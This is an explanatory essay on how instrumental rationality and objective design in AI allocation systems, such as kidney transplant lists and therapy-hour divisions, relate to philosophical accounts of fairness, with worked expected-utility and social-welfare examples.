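# AI's Instrumental Rationality and Human Moral Judgement in Deciding Who Gets What

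## What instrumental rationality is and what makes a decision distributive

Instrumental rationality means taking effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Computer scientists have mostly designed artificial intelligence on this model. A person supplies a goal, and the system searches for the actions most likely to achieve it. Public agencies and companies use automated systems to help divide organs, care, money and school places among people who all want them. People who judge the results care whether the system met its goal, but also who needed the good most, who had been promised it and how the decision was made. Their moral sensibilities, or dispositions to notice, feel and judge fairness and unfairness, sometimes conflict with the most efficient answer. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about the source of this conflict.

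### One kidney and two patients

Suppose a clinic has one donated kidney and two patients who could receive it. Ana is 34, and a successful transplant would let her live 20 years longer than she would on dialysis. Her immune system makes rejection likely, so her chance of success is 0.6. Boris is 61 and would gain 10 years from a successful transplant, with a 0.9 chance of success. He has waited six years for a kidney, and Ana has waited one. An administrator asks a computer to find the best option.

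The computer cannot answer the request until the administrator says what "best" means. Ana should get the kidney if it means the most years of life on average, but Boris should if it means the operation most likely to succeed or the longest time spent waiting. A faster computer or better medical data would not remove the need to choose between these meanings.

Real waiting lists pose the same problem on a larger scale. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, most of them in need of a kidney, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants of all kinds in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). When an organ becomes available, a national automated system lists possible recipients in order of priority, using criteria that somebody had to choose.

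### Means, ends and the expected-utility rule

Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps towards quitting. Instrumental rationality does not require the end to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He is coherent if he presses the button, because the action fits his aims and beliefs. Whether he has any reason to press it is a separate question, and philosophers since Hume and Kant have disagreed about whether reason can answer it.

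People can also make their intentions coherent by giving up an end instead of taking the means to it. Suppose a student intends to pass a class and believes that cheating is the only way. If people ought to take whatever means their intentions require, the student ought to cheat, which few philosophers accept. One fix that Way discusses is to prohibit only the combination of intending an end, believing a means is necessary for it and not taking that means. The student can then comply by giving up on passing. People often drop an end when they dislike the means, but a machine with a fixed goal cannot do so unless its designer made that possible.

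People also pursue many ends at once. Way points out that flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but a slower route can be the rational choice if it allows a visit to friends. A route planner that scores only travel time will always choose the plane, which is correct reasoning from an incomplete description of what the traveller wants.

Where outcomes are uncertain, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides into three parts. A utility function gives each outcome a number for its value, a probability function gives each outcome a number for its likelihood, and a rule combines them. For an action with possible outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, the rule is:

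EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

The agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results and chooses the action with the highest total. If the clinic takes extra years of life as its measure of value, and a failed transplant adds none, the calculation is short:

- Kidney to Ana: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12
- Kidney to Boris: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- 12 is more than 9, so Ana gets the kidney.

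If the clinic instead scores a successful operation as 1 and a failed one as 0, the totals become 0.6 for Ana and 0.9 for Boris, so Boris gets the kidney. The probabilities and the rule have not changed.

The rule permits a very wide range of goals, as a 1944 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows. The theorem sets four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. The person can compare any two gambles; the preferences do not run in a circle; a low enough probability can offset any outcome, however good or bad; and mixing two gambles in equal proportion with a third does not change their order. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A clinic that always gives the organ to the patient who has waited longest can meet all four, with years of waiting as its utility. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's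 *Decision Theory* calls the theory a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate. Calling someone a "maximiser" is therefore a weaker accusation than it sounds, because a maximiser need not count only money or only survival.

Two limits of the theory matter when dividing things between people. One is that the first condition is demanding. A committee that cannot tell how many years of life would outweigh five years of waiting has no complete ranking of its options, and decision theorists treat such incommensurable goods as a standing challenge to the theory. The other is that the theorem concerns a single decision-maker. It fixes that person's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so it supplies no common scale for adding Ana's utility to Boris's. In the calculation above, the clinic itself decided to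 count a year of Ana's life the same as a year of Boris's.

### The standard design of an AI agent, and three kinds of system

In computer science, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes a standard model that AI has followed since its beginnings, in which designers build systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. The designer writes an objective function, a formula that scores each possible outcome, and an optimiser searches the available options for the one with the best score. A program that learns from experience receives a numerical reward after its actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward it can expect. In both cases the goal comes from outside the system. Russell argues that the model becomes untenable in real-world use because people can rarely specify their objectives completely and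 correctly. They often write down a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters.

Only some of the systems that divide goods follow this design closely.

Many allocation systems apply fixed rules. For US kidneys, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the allocation rules, computes a survival score for every adult candidate from age, years on dialysis, diabetes status and whether the patient has had an organ transplant before. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives several examples. A 52-year-old without diabetes, not yet on dialysis and with no earlier transplant, scores 18%, which is within the top 20% of candidates and gives the patient priority for the best fifth of kidneys. A 22-year-old with diabetes, nearly seven years of dialysis and earlier transplants scores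 32%, which is too high for priority. The network does not use the score for the other four-fifths of kidneys, and instead ranks candidates by points for waiting time, immune matching and other factors.

A computer that applies this rule only calculates a sum and compares it with a cut-off. The means-end reasoning was done earlier, by the people who wanted the longest-lasting kidneys to go to the patients likely to live longest. They also accepted the score as a proxy for how long a patient will live. On a scale where 0.5 means no predictive power and 1.0 means perfect prediction, the four facts reach 0.69, compared with about 0.72 for a model that uses every available factor. The network's kidney committee asked for only four to keep the score simple and transparent. OPTN concedes that the score separates very different patients better than similar ones, so it uses the score only to sort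 candidates into two broad groups.

An optimiser searches for the best way to meet a written objective. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* describes how the network's lung committee used one to design a points system. Decision-makers first choose the outcome they want, such as the fewest deaths on the waiting list, and the constraints they will not relax, such as no wider gap between blood types in access to transplants. The software then finds the weights for each factor that best achieve this. It cannot choose the aim, and people who knew the field well disagreed about how much each factor should count. An analysis of the lung rules then in force found that distance from the donor hospital carried 81% of the weight and survival after transplant 3%. In a 2020 exercise, the wider transplant community gave survival 19.4% and medical urgency 17.9%.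 In October of that year, the committee gave survival 12.9% and urgency 28.5%. The same approach was only at an early stage for kidneys. HRSA's *A Year in Review* reports that the federal health agency directed the network to pause related policy work until it had dealt with organs going to patients out of the listed order.

Language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in words, fit the standard design least well. Developers train them to optimise measures such as the accuracy of predicted text or the ratings that answers receive, but nobody writes a formula for who should get a kidney. Any standards a model applies to Ana and Boris come from its training, and researchers have to discover them by asking it questions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes. The larger models' choices contradicted each other less often, and a utility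 function predicted them more accurately.

That result shows that the models' choices are consistent. By the theorem above, choices can fit a utility function without anything inside the model searching for a maximum. Earlier work had found preferences that no trainer intended, including a higher value on people of some nationalities than of others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences also motivate them in other work. They offered models outcomes that the models ranked highly in exchange for better work on realistic tasks, and measured whether the quality of the work changed. They concluded that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. A model may therefore consistently favour one patient when a researcher asks it to choose, but not pursue that patient's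 interests in other work.

### What makes a decision distributive

A distributive decision settles how benefits or burdens are divided among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* describes an agent who distributes and several people with claims on what the agent has to give. A claim is a reason, owed to a particular person, to give that person a good. It differs from a reason to produce more good overall. An official who works out how much food to store for a future emergency is choosing the means to a common purpose. When the emergency comes and the stores run short, the same official has to decide who eats. The people in the queue now have conflicting claims, and anyone the official wrongly turns away has a complaint of their own, even if the store did a great deal of good overall.

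People bring at least six considerations to such decisions:

- Total benefit is the amount of good that a division produces altogether, whoever receives it.
- Need is how badly off a person will be without the good, and it is why emergency rooms treat the sickest first.
- Equality calls for equal shares or, where nobody can divide the good, an equal chance of getting it.
- Desert is what a person has earned by effort, merit or sacrifice, as when a past organ donor who falls ill moves up the list.
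- Prior claims arise from promises, laws and settled expectations, so that someone who has been promised the whole pie can ask for all of it.
- Procedure covers how the decider reached the result, including whether people could put their case and whether they had to reveal humiliating facts about themselves.

The considerations conflict, and sometimes a single one supports different choices depending on how it is measured. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live 10 years each. Maximising total benefit can mean saving the most lives, which favours the three, or saving the most years of life, which favours the one by 60 to 30.

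Persad and colleagues examined eight principles for allocating scarce treatments and concluded that none is enough alone. They also argue that doctors can't avoid the choice by appealing to "medical need", because medical facts can help predict how a patient will fare but can't determine how much that should count. Some of their verdicts go against common practice. They reject first-come, first-served because it favours well-off people, who hear of a treatment sooner and travel to it faster. US kidney allocation still gives points for waiting time, although the wait can be counted from the start of dialysis, which reduces the advantage of registering early. They also reject treating the sickest first, because a patient who is healthier today may be worse off when their own organ fails later. Anyone who writes an objective for a clinic takes a side in these disputes, even by leaving a consideration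 out.

### Four possible sources of the conflict

Suppose the computer chooses Ana, and Boris's family calls the decision unfair. The problem could lie in instrumental reasoning itself. On this view, Boris's six years of waiting give him a claim, and a decider that treats those years as one more quantity to trade against others misunderstands what a claim is, whatever formula it uses. A simpler explanation is that the clinic chose the wrong goal. It counted years of life but not time spent waiting, and a better objective would have produced a decision the family could accept.

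The family might instead object that nothing in the process could feel anything for Boris. Sympathy and indignation may help people notice what a case involves and how much it matters, and a system without feelings might miss this even with a well-chosen goal. Or the family might object to who made the decision. Perhaps they would have accepted the same answer, for the same reasons, from a doctor who had met both patients.

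Evidence can help separate these explanations. Changing the goal should remove the complaint if the goal is at fault, but no change of goal will remove it if the fault lies in instrumental reasoning. Researchers can also tell some people that a doctor gave Ana the kidney and others that a computer did. Because the decision is the same, any difference in their judgements comes from who they were told made it.

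## Whether reason can judge ends as well as means

When the clinic told its computer to count years of life, it may have chosen a bad goal. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mistake that would be. Some think people can reason badly about goals just as they can about routes or doses, so a clinic with an unfair goal is to that extent irrational. Others think reasoning starts only once somebody wants something. In their view, an unfair goal may be cruel or unjust but can't be irrational, and a computer that finds the best means to it has done all that reason can do.

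### Hume and the modern instrumentalists

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the second view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and by passions he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions. Hume argued that reason discovers what is true and false, and that a desire can't be either because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. Reason therefore has no grounds for rejecting a desire. Hume accepted the consequence that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

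Reason can still expose a mistake on which a desire rests. Suppose an official at the clinic wants her cousin to have the kidney because she thinks he has the best chance of surviving. If test results show otherwise, she loses her grounds for choosing him. But if she knows he has the worst chance and wants him to have it anyway, there is no mistake for reason to correct. Hume would still have disapproved of her. He thought people condemn such conduct because of how they feel about it, and that reason alone could not lead them to do so.

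Hume also held that reason can fault a choice of means only when it rests on a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty this creates with a case from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the fire kills him. Because he has no false beliefs, Hume can't call him irrational. Many philosophers conclude that Hume doubted whether reason governs action at all, even in the choice of means.

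Modern instrumentalists usually agree that the man on the windowsill is irrational. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige, 2001) defines their doctrine as the claim that people can choose means more or less rationally, but their ends are neither rational nor irrational. The doctrine still allows one end to count against another. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) gives the example of a person whose desire for leisure would frustrate a career that matters more to them. An instrumentalist can advise this person to work harder, but only by appealing to something else the person wants.

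The doctrine appeals partly because it fits a scientific picture of the world, which contains people's desires but no objective values to measure them against. It also draws support from the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that a reason for someone to act must connect with something that person already cares about, since otherwise it could not motivate them.

Whether reason can judge ends depends partly on what counts as an end. Fehige ties ends to feeling. Roughly, a person desires something if picturing it fully and vividly, while calm, sober and awake, would please her. An official who allocates kidneys might believe that her only end is to save the most years of life, yet feel dismay when she pictures Boris going home without a kidney after six years of waiting. On Fehige's account, her dismay is evidence about what her ends are. This kind of instrumentalism takes feelings into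 account, but it gives no grounds for criticizing an official who pictures the scene clearly and feels nothing.

The same gap appears with people who do wrong efficiently. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, uses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has decided to kill someone and does what the killing requires. A hospital manager who sells places on a waiting list, hides the payments and never gets caught also chooses effective means. Instrumentalists can call both wicked and support punishing them, but they can't say that either has reasoned badly unless his crime puts at risk some other end he has, such as staying out of prison.

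Some defenders of the view try to narrow the gap by ignoring desires that would not survive accurate information and calm reflection. This helps only if the manager's greed rests on an error. One could also ignore desires that are objectionable in themselves, but Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that this gives up Hume's position, because it needs a standard for ends that does not come from what the person wants.

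### Kant's two kinds of imperative

Immanuel Kant thought that reason supplies a standard for judging ends. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do as a means to something they will, from categorical imperatives, which apply whatever their ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a hypothetical imperative is "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT", the entrance test for US law schools. A person who gives up on law school can ignore it. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" is categorical, so it applies even to people who don't care about the swimmer.

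Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it, so far as reason governs their conduct. A person wills an end when they set out to bring it about, which takes more than wanting it. Someone can coherently want a BMW for years without intending to do the kind of job that would pay for one.

Kant derived the content of the moral law from the idea that it binds everyone unconditionally. A law that depended on a desire would bind only people with that desire, and one that depended on a more basic law, such as a duty to obey God, would bind only people subject to that law. Without any such condition, the moral law can demand only that people act on principles that could hold as laws for everyone. The official who wants to move her cousin up the list can test her plan this way. If all officials moved their relatives up whenever they could, there would soon be no working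 list for her cousin to move up. Kant considers her plan a failure of reason as well as of kindness, because it depends on other people following a rule from which she exempts herself.

The philosopher Philippa Foot questioned whether moral rules give everyone a reason to obey just because they apply to everyone. The rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them, but those people may have no reason to obey. A defender of Kant therefore has to show that moral rules give such people reasons, even though etiquette may not. Kant thought this needed a long argument, whereas hypothetical imperatives required "no special discussion".

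### Korsgaard's argument that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard denies that the principle of taking the means to one's ends is so easy to explain. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that nobody can be under a requirement to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends that reason requires. Her argument, with some steps from her later work, runs as follows:

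1. The instrumental principle tells people to take the means to their ends. If it is a real requirement, a person who ignores it makes a mistake.
2. Merely wanting an end does not bring the principle into play. A person who would like to be healthy makes no mistake by staying on the sofa until they have willed to be healthy.
3. Willing an end can't simply mean pursuing it. If it did, anyone who stopped exercising would no longer will to be healthy, and nobody could ever break the principle.
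4. Willing an end must therefore involve treating it as something one has reason to pursue, even at moments when one is tempted to do something else.
5. If there is no reason to will the end, there is no reason to take the means.
6. The instrumental principle therefore gives people reasons only if other principles settle which ends they have reason to will.
7. It follows that the instrumental principle can't be the only principle of practical reason. The abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* calls the view that it is the only one "incoherent".

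Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, extends the argument by claiming that Kant was wrong to think that hypothetical imperatives get their force from desire and that only the moral law therefore needed a special defence. She argues that both come from what it is to act. To will an end is to make oneself its cause. The causes available to a person are means, which yields the instrumental principle. Causes also work according to laws, and a free will has to supply its own, which yields the moral law. If she is right, the Mafioso can't accept the instrumental principle and treat the moral law as optional.

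Steps 4 and 5 are the most open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and they can do so competently or incompetently. Kant's example of a poisoner raises the same problem. A poisoner who intends to kill but won't obtain poison seems just as muddled as a doctor who intends to cure but won't prescribe, although only the doctor has a good end.

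The reading of the principle that lets the student give up on passing instead of cheating can also explain this case. The poisoner can comply by giving up the murder, and the principle never gives him a reason to buy poison, so it doesn't have to be supplemented with principles about ends. But Wallace and Kiesewetter discuss another problem with this reading. If coherence is separate from good reasons, people may have no reason to care whether they are coherent.

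Korsgaard also argues that a person who always lets fear or laziness divert them never really wills anything, and so does not exist as an agent. Critics reply that this gives people a reason to follow through often enough to remain agents, but not to do so every time.

### Finlay's Humean reply and Kong's objection

A simpler challenge to Hume's followers underlies Korsgaard's argument. They say that reason requires nothing of people independently of their desires, but it seems to require them to take the means to their ends whether or not they want to. If Hume's followers accept that requirement, they have no obvious grounds for rejecting a moral one.

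In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay denies that reason issues even this one command. He sets two tests for any command of reason. People must be able to break it, since otherwise it gives no guidance, and it must be evidently reasonable to expect people to keep it. He tries several formulations. One of them, a command to pursue or abandon whatever one desires, fails the second test. Someone might value world peace and believe that it can be achieved only by killing half the world's population. That person can reasonably refuse to kill them and still value peace.

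On the most plausible formulation of the instrumental norm, a person who intends an end and believes an act is necessary for it should either intend the act or give up the end. Finlay agrees that this is reasonable but argues that nobody can break it, because to intend an end is already to intend to do whatever one believes it takes. He considers a smoker who has resolved never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. If the smoker knows what he is doing, he has dropped his resolution or replaced it with a weaker one, perhaps while deceiving himself about the change. He may still wish he were a non-smoker, but he no longer intends to be one from that moment on.

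Finlay proposes that "ought" always expresses a relation to some end rather than a command. "You ought to give Ana the kidney" means, roughly, that doing so serves a particular end, such as more years of life. The claim could be true relative to that end but false relative to another, such as rewarding patience. On this view, reason alone does not supply a further "ought" that has authority over all the others.

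This blocks Korsgaard's argument at step 1, but it commits Finlay to saying that the man on the windowsill no longer intends to escape, however sincerely he insists that he does. Finlay also concedes that a person in a rage may overlook a standing intention, and he suggests that the person may have forgotten it or may not really have it at that moment. Readers who find these descriptions forced will think that people can break the principle. Finlay and Korsgaard do agree that one popular position is unstable, namely that reason requires only that people take effective means.

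Kong objects that Korsgaard misreads Kant. Kant called hypothetical imperatives analytic because they follow from the idea of willing an end, and the categorical imperative synthetic because it does not. Kong argues that this division makes no sense if both have the same source. For her, the standards for choosing means are accurate knowledge of the world and practical effectiveness, and a Mafioso can fully meet both. Moral criticism of him then comes from outside his planning. If planning already contained moral reasoning, Kong argues, morality would lose its distinct authority to criticise it.

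The objection is only a limited problem for Korsgaard as a point about Kant, since she now says openly that she is correcting him. It matters more as a rival account of wrongdoing. On Kong's reading, the Mafioso can choose his means flawlessly and still violate reason, because reason includes more than that choice.

### Weber's two kinds of rationality and Horkheimer's charge

The German sociologist Max Weber drew a related distinction to describe how people behave. In *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920, he called action instrumentally rational when a person weighs means, ends and side effects against one another, and value-rational when a person does something because they believe it is right in itself, whatever its prospects of success. A doctor acts in the second way if she refuses to exaggerate her patient's symptoms on a transplant form because she believes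 lying is wrong, even though the lie could save him. Weber noted that such conduct looks irrational from the instrumental standpoint, and more so the more absolute the value is. He did not think this settled which way people should act, and he doubted that any science could choose between ultimate values.

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan gives an everyday example of reasoning that is not about means. Suppose you want to respect a housemate's privacy, so you knock on the door and wait for an answer. Knocking is what respecting their privacy amounts to in that situation, not a means of producing more privacy, and working this out takes thought.

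In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), the German philosopher Max Horkheimer distinguished subjective reason, which people use to choose means to ends they take for granted, from objective reason, which thinkers since Plato had used to ask which ends are worth having. He argued that modern societies had come to recognise only subjective reason. In his view, people still respected ideals such as justice and equality, but these ideals had lost their rational support, so people could defend justice over injustice only by saying that they preferred it.

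Horkheimer described a change in what people accept as a reason, and that could have happened whether or not Hume was right. But if Hume was right that reason could never judge ends, people lost only an illusion. To call the change a loss of reason, Horkheimer needed to show that objective reason was sound. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas later complained that Horkheimer's criticism left him with no standard to justify that criticism. Habermas looked for one in how people give and test reasons when they try to reach agreement.

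### Gauthier, Sen and Rawls on fairness and rational choice

If reason does not condemn an unfair end directly, it might still do so indirectly, by showing that unfairness is against a person's own interests. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), starting from people who take no interest in one another's welfare. Suppose two such people make a deal. If both keep it, each gains 3. If both break it, each gains 1. If only one breaks it, that person gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each person gains 1 more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, so two ordinary maximisers both break it and gain only 1 each.

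Gauthier argued that self-interested people would do better to become constrained maximisers, who keep fair agreements with others who will do the same. The benefit depends on how well people can tell who is honest. Suppose that honest people always recognise each other, and that they detect a cheat with probability *d* and then refuse to cooperate. With an honest partner, a cheat gets 4 if undetected and 1 if detected, for an expected payoff of 4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. An honest person gets 3, and so does better than a cheat whenever *d* is more than one third.

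Gauthier also derived a rule for the terms of agreement. Each side's concession is the fraction of its greatest possible gain that it gives up, and a rational bargain makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. Two people dividing £100 would each receive £50 if they value every pound equally and neither gets anything without a deal.

Critics accept that being known as honest can benefit people, but many deny that this makes each honest act rational. Once the other person has done their part, breaking the deal still yields 4 instead of 3. Gauthier's morality also covers only people who can benefit one another, which is a more serious problem for deciding who gets what. He accepted that it does not protect those with nothing to offer, and a patient too ill to repay anyone may be one of them. The bargain also depends on what each side has beforehand. Gauthier ruled out holdings gained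 by making others worse off, and critics reply that this assumes a moral principle he was supposed to derive.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the Indian economist Amartya Sen objected that economists used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, values and actual choices, as if these never differed. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you act to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare improves when it stops. If hearing about it makes you feel no worse, but you act because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for them. Sen proposed that people also rank the preference rankings they could have, so someone can wish they had more public-spirited preferences than the ones they act on.

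Whether commitment conflicts with the standard theory depends on what "preference" means. If a preference is a ranking by one's own welfare, Sen has found choices that the theory can't explain. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and others use the word for a ranking that takes everything into account, including moral judgements. A committed person can then maximise like anyone else. Sen later made the stronger claim that people sometimes set their own goals aside to make room for someone else's. The philosopher Philip Pettit found this hard to accept, because a person who chooses to make room for another's goal seems to have adopted that goal.

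The American philosopher John Rawls treated fairness as separate from rationality. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he called people rational when they choose and pursue their own ends intelligently, and reasonable when they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep them if others do. A party with a strong bargaining position can make a demand that is perfectly rational but unreasonable. Rawls rejected attempts such as Gauthier's to derive the reasonable from the rational. He also withdrew a remark in his *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the theory of justice was part of the theory of rational choice. In that book, rational parties choose principles without knowing their own place in society, and arrive at a form of maximin. Rawls later attributed the fairness of this choice to the parties' ignorance, which stops anyone from bargaining for an advantage.

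Rawls's critics ask who decides what is reasonable. If "reasonable" already means "willing to be fair", then calling the corrupt hospital manager unreasonable only repeats the charge that he is unfair and gives him no new reason to change. Rawls could accept this, because he did not claim that an unreasonable person makes an error in logic. His distinction between the reasonable and the rational describes well how people ordinarily criticize each other, but it does not prove to someone unwilling to be fair that rationality requires fairness.

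### When the end itself is a fair division

However these disputes are settled, instrumental rationality does not by itself favour efficiency over fairness, or fairness over efficiency, though it is commonly assumed to favour efficiency. Suppose an official is deciding whether Ana or Boris gets the kidney. It would give Ana 12 extra years of life and Boris 9, so tossing a coin would give an average of 10.5. If the official's end is the most years of life, she should give the kidney to Ana, but if her end is an equal chance for each, she should toss the coin. Instrumental rationality requires effectiveness in reaching an end, which is easy to confuse with getting the largest total benefit.

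The inference is valid, but it assumes that fairness can serve as an end without losing anything important. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe someone who has promised to drive a friend to the airport. The promise would be just as binding if breaking it would lead five other people to keep promises they would otherwise break. Fairness often seems to work the same way. An official who wanted as many fair decisions as possible might cheat Boris once to prevent five unfair decisions elsewhere, but an official who thought she owed Boris a fair decision would refuse.

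Stating the end more carefully can remove this difference. The official's aim could be that she herself treats nobody unfairly, and some philosophers rank outcomes relative to a person in this way. The ranking can then match the verdict, but it may still misdescribe her reason, because she refuses to cheat Boris for his sake, not to keep her own record clean. A formula can thus give results that respect the earlier distinction between a claim and a quantity of good without representing that distinction.

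People also have to decide what a fair division is before they can look for means to it. In the kidney case, it could mean equal chances, priority for the longest wait or priority for the greatest need. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that many important ends, such as loyalty to one's friends, are vague at first, and that people must specify them before they can calculate anything. Much of the moral disagreement about a distributive decision occurs at this stage.

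For a follower of Hume, the supposed conflict between instrumental rationality and moral sensibility is a conflict between ends. Boris's family wants patience to count, the clinic wants to maximise years of life, and neither is more rational than the other. Moral feelings matter because they give people some of their ends. An AI system with a fair objective would be no less rational than one that maximises years of life, and people who dislike an AI system's decisions should argue with whoever wrote its objective.

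Kant's followers see a deeper divide, between instrumental reasoning and reason as a whole. They can agree that a better objective would produce better decisions. But an optimiser with a fixed objective does not evaluate whether anyone has reason to pursue it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum raised this limitation as a criticism of his own field in the 1970s. On Korsgaard's account, such a program does not even will the end it serves, because it has not committed itself to anything. The people who set the objective would still have to decide whether Boris's six years should count, and they could not settle that by pointing out how well the program had met the objective.

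## How the choice of objective decides who gets what

A kidney can go to only one patient, so changing the objective can at most change who gets it. Because a therapist's time can be split in any proportion, even a small change in the objective alters the shares. Suppose the clinic has 100 hours of therapy to divide between Ana and a new patient, Ben. Without therapy they would be equally badly off, and the clinic scores that condition as zero. With x hours, Ana's benefit is 3√x and Ben's is √x.

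The square roots mean that therapy has diminishing returns. Ana's first 25 hours bring her 15 units of benefit, and she needs another 75 hours to gain 15 more. The 3 means that any number of hours helps Ana three times as much as it would help Ben. To compare the two patients, the clinic has to choose a common scale of benefit, just as it chose to count a year of Ana's life the same as a year of Boris's.

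### Four objectives and four divisions

The utilitarian sum is the total benefit across all persons, regardless of who receives it. If Ana gets x hours and Ben gets y, the optimiser maximises 3√x + √y. One more hour adds about 3/(2√x) to Ana's benefit and 1/(2√y) to Ben's. If these amounts differ, moving time to the patient who gains more from it raises the total, so the best division makes them equal. That happens when √x = 3√y, or x = 9y, so Ana gets 90 hours and Ben gets 10.

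Priority weighting counts a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off. One way is to score each patient by the square root of their benefit. Raising a patient's benefit from 1 to 4 then adds as much to the score as raising it from 4 to 9. As before, the last hour should add the same amount to the score whichever patient gets it. This gives x = 3^(2/3) × y, or about 2.08y, so Ana gets 68 hours and Ben gets 32.

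The product rule multiplies the benefits. The score is 3√x × √y, or 3√(xy), which is largest when x and y are equal, so each patient gets 50 hours.

Maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Giving more time to whichever of Ana and Ben benefits less raises the score, so the best division makes their benefits, 3√x and √y, equal. Ana gets 10 hours and Ben gets 90.

| Objective | Hours (Ana / Ben) | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit | Total |
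|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 90 / 10 | 28.5 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Priority weighting (square root) | 68 / 32 | 24.7 | 5.7 | 30.4 |
| Product of benefits | 50 / 50 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 28.3 |
| Maximin | 10 / 90 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19.0 |

Each step towards equal benefits lowers the total, and with each step Ana loses more for every unit Ben gains. She loses 1.5 units per unit he gains in the move from the sum to priority weighting, 2.5 from priority weighting to the product rule, and 4.9 from the product rule to maximin. The total is 4% below its maximum under priority weighting, 11% below under the product rule and 40% below under maximin.

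All four divisions are Pareto efficient, meaning that no one could increase one patient's share without reducing the other's. Pareto efficiency therefore gives no reason to choose one over another.

### The formula behind the four objectives

All four objectives belong to one family. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose that designers of AI systems write fairness into the objective with formulas such as this one, where u is each person's benefit:

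- Score = the sum of u^(1−a) / (1−a), when a is zero or more but not 1
- Score = the sum of log u, when a = 1

Setting a to 0 gives the plain sum, and setting it to 0.5 gives the square-root version of priority weighting. When a is 1, the main formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. This gives the product rule, because adding logarithms ranks divisions in the same order as multiplying the benefits. As a grows without limit, the result approaches maximin.

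The number a sets how much more a benefit counts when it goes to the person who has less. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) expresses this as an exchange rate. If Ana has u₁ and Ben has the smaller amount u₂, one more unit for Ben makes up for Ana losing (u₁/u₂)^a units. If Ana has 20 and Ben has 5, a unit for Ben makes up for Ana losing one unit when a is 0, two when a is 0.5, four when a is 1 and sixteen when a is 2.

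In the therapy example, the ratio of Ana's hours to Ben's is 9^((1−a)/(1+a)), so they get equal hours when a = 1. Ana gets more hours when a is below 1 because therapy helps her more, and fewer when a is above 1 because that same advantage means she needs less time to reach any given benefit. At a = 2, she gets 32 hours and Ben gets 68, the reverse of the division at a = 0.5.

Someone has to choose a, and *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that it is often unclear in advance which value suits an application. Engineers who divide network capacity often use a = 1, which can be justified separately as the outcome of a fair bargain. Another bargaining rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have had, and Chen and Hooker note that Gauthier's philosophy implies it. In the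 therapy example, this rule happens to give the same division as a = 1. Ana and Ben get 50 hours each, which gives each of them 71% of the benefit they would have had from all 100.

Chen and Hooker also describe a rule whose setting may be easier to interpret. For two people, it follows maximin until equality reduces total benefit too much, then switches to maximizing the total. The switch can be abrupt. In the therapy example, maximin yields 12.6 fewer units of total benefit than maximizing the total does, so a clinic willing to give up 13 units gives Ben 90 hours, while a clinic willing to give up only 12 gives him 10.

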